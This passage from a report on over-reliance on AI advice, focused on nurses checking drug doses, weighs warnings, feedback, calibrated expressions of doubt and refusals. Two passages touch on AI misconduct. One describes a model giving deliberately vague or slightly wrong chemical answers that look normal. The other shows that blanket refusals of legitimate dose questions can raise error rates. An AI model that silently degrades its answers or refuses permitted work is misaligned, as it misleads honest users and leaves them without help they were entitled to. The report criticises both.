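The measures that Bo and colleagues tested tended to reduce all reliance on the AI, including reliance on good advice, and this was their main weakness. In some conditions, people also became more confident after deciding wrongly whether to follow the AI. Each person answered only four questions, so the experiment did not test whether people keep reading a warning after they have seen it many times.

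Feedback had the largest effect in the table, but it is rarely possible on a ward because nobody tells nurses the right dose afterwards. Hospitals could give nurses feedback in training, using fictional patients.

Expressions of doubt can be more selective than a fixed warning. Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *I'm Not Sure, But*, found that people agreed with a system less often, and answered medical questions more accurately, when it used first-person phrases such as the one in the title. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect. The benefit depends on whether the model sounds doubtful on the right occasions. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and nurses rely on 87% of confident answers and 9% of doubtful ones, the averages in Rel-A.I. If every answer sounds confident, they accept about 44 errors. The assistant could instead express doubt about 200 answers:

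- If these include 40 of the 50 errors, nurses accept about 12 errors and look up about 125 more right answers than before.
- If it picks the 200 at random, they include only ten errors. Nurses accept about 36 errors and look up about 148 more right answers.

If each search takes two minutes, the well-aimed doubts would lead nurses to spend about four hours checking right answers and would keep them from accepting about 31 wrong ones. That seems worthwhile for drug doses, though perhaps not for restaurant recommendations.

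Users can also notice signs of error in the answer itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The paper suggests using software to find and highlight such contradictions. This would not help when the explanation is consistent but the answer is still wrong, such as when a dose is calculated correctly from the wrong weight.

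### Safeguards that help or hinder each other

Some changes to a model could reduce both misuse and over-reliance. A model that holds its position under pressure is harder for a fraudster to wear down and less likely to retract a correct dose because a nurse misremembers it. But developers would also have to train it to change its answer when given good evidence, or it would keep its wrong answers just as firmly.

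Other safeguards reduce one risk but increase the other. A developer worried about poisoners might make a model's answers about toxic chemicals vague or slightly wrong instead of having it refuse. An attacker would get less help, but an honest chemist could rely on an error that looks like a normal answer. An open refusal is safer for the chemist. Detailed expressions of doubt help ordinary users avoid over-reliance, but they could also show an attacker which steps of a dangerous procedure need checking. A developer can avoid this by leaving them out of answers that its misuse rules already restrict.

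Refusals also have a downside, because people who get no answer will look elsewhere. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of doses wrong and its developer makes it refuse all questions about doses. Some nurses will turn to a drug reference that is wrong 1% of the time, and others to a worse chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time. If 30% of them use the worse chatbot, the average error rate rises to 6.7%. Refusing reduces errors only if fewer than about 21% use the worse chatbot.

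Bean and colleagues did not test refusals, but their comparison is mildly encouraging because people who used their normal sources did no worse than those with a language model, and in one respect did better. However, the people using their normal sources could easily reach the NHS website. A nurse on a night shift without a drug reference might do worse. A developer could reduce that risk by naming a reliable source in the refusal. It could test the wording by giving nurses a dosing question, having the model refuse to answer it, and recording where they go next and what dose they choose.
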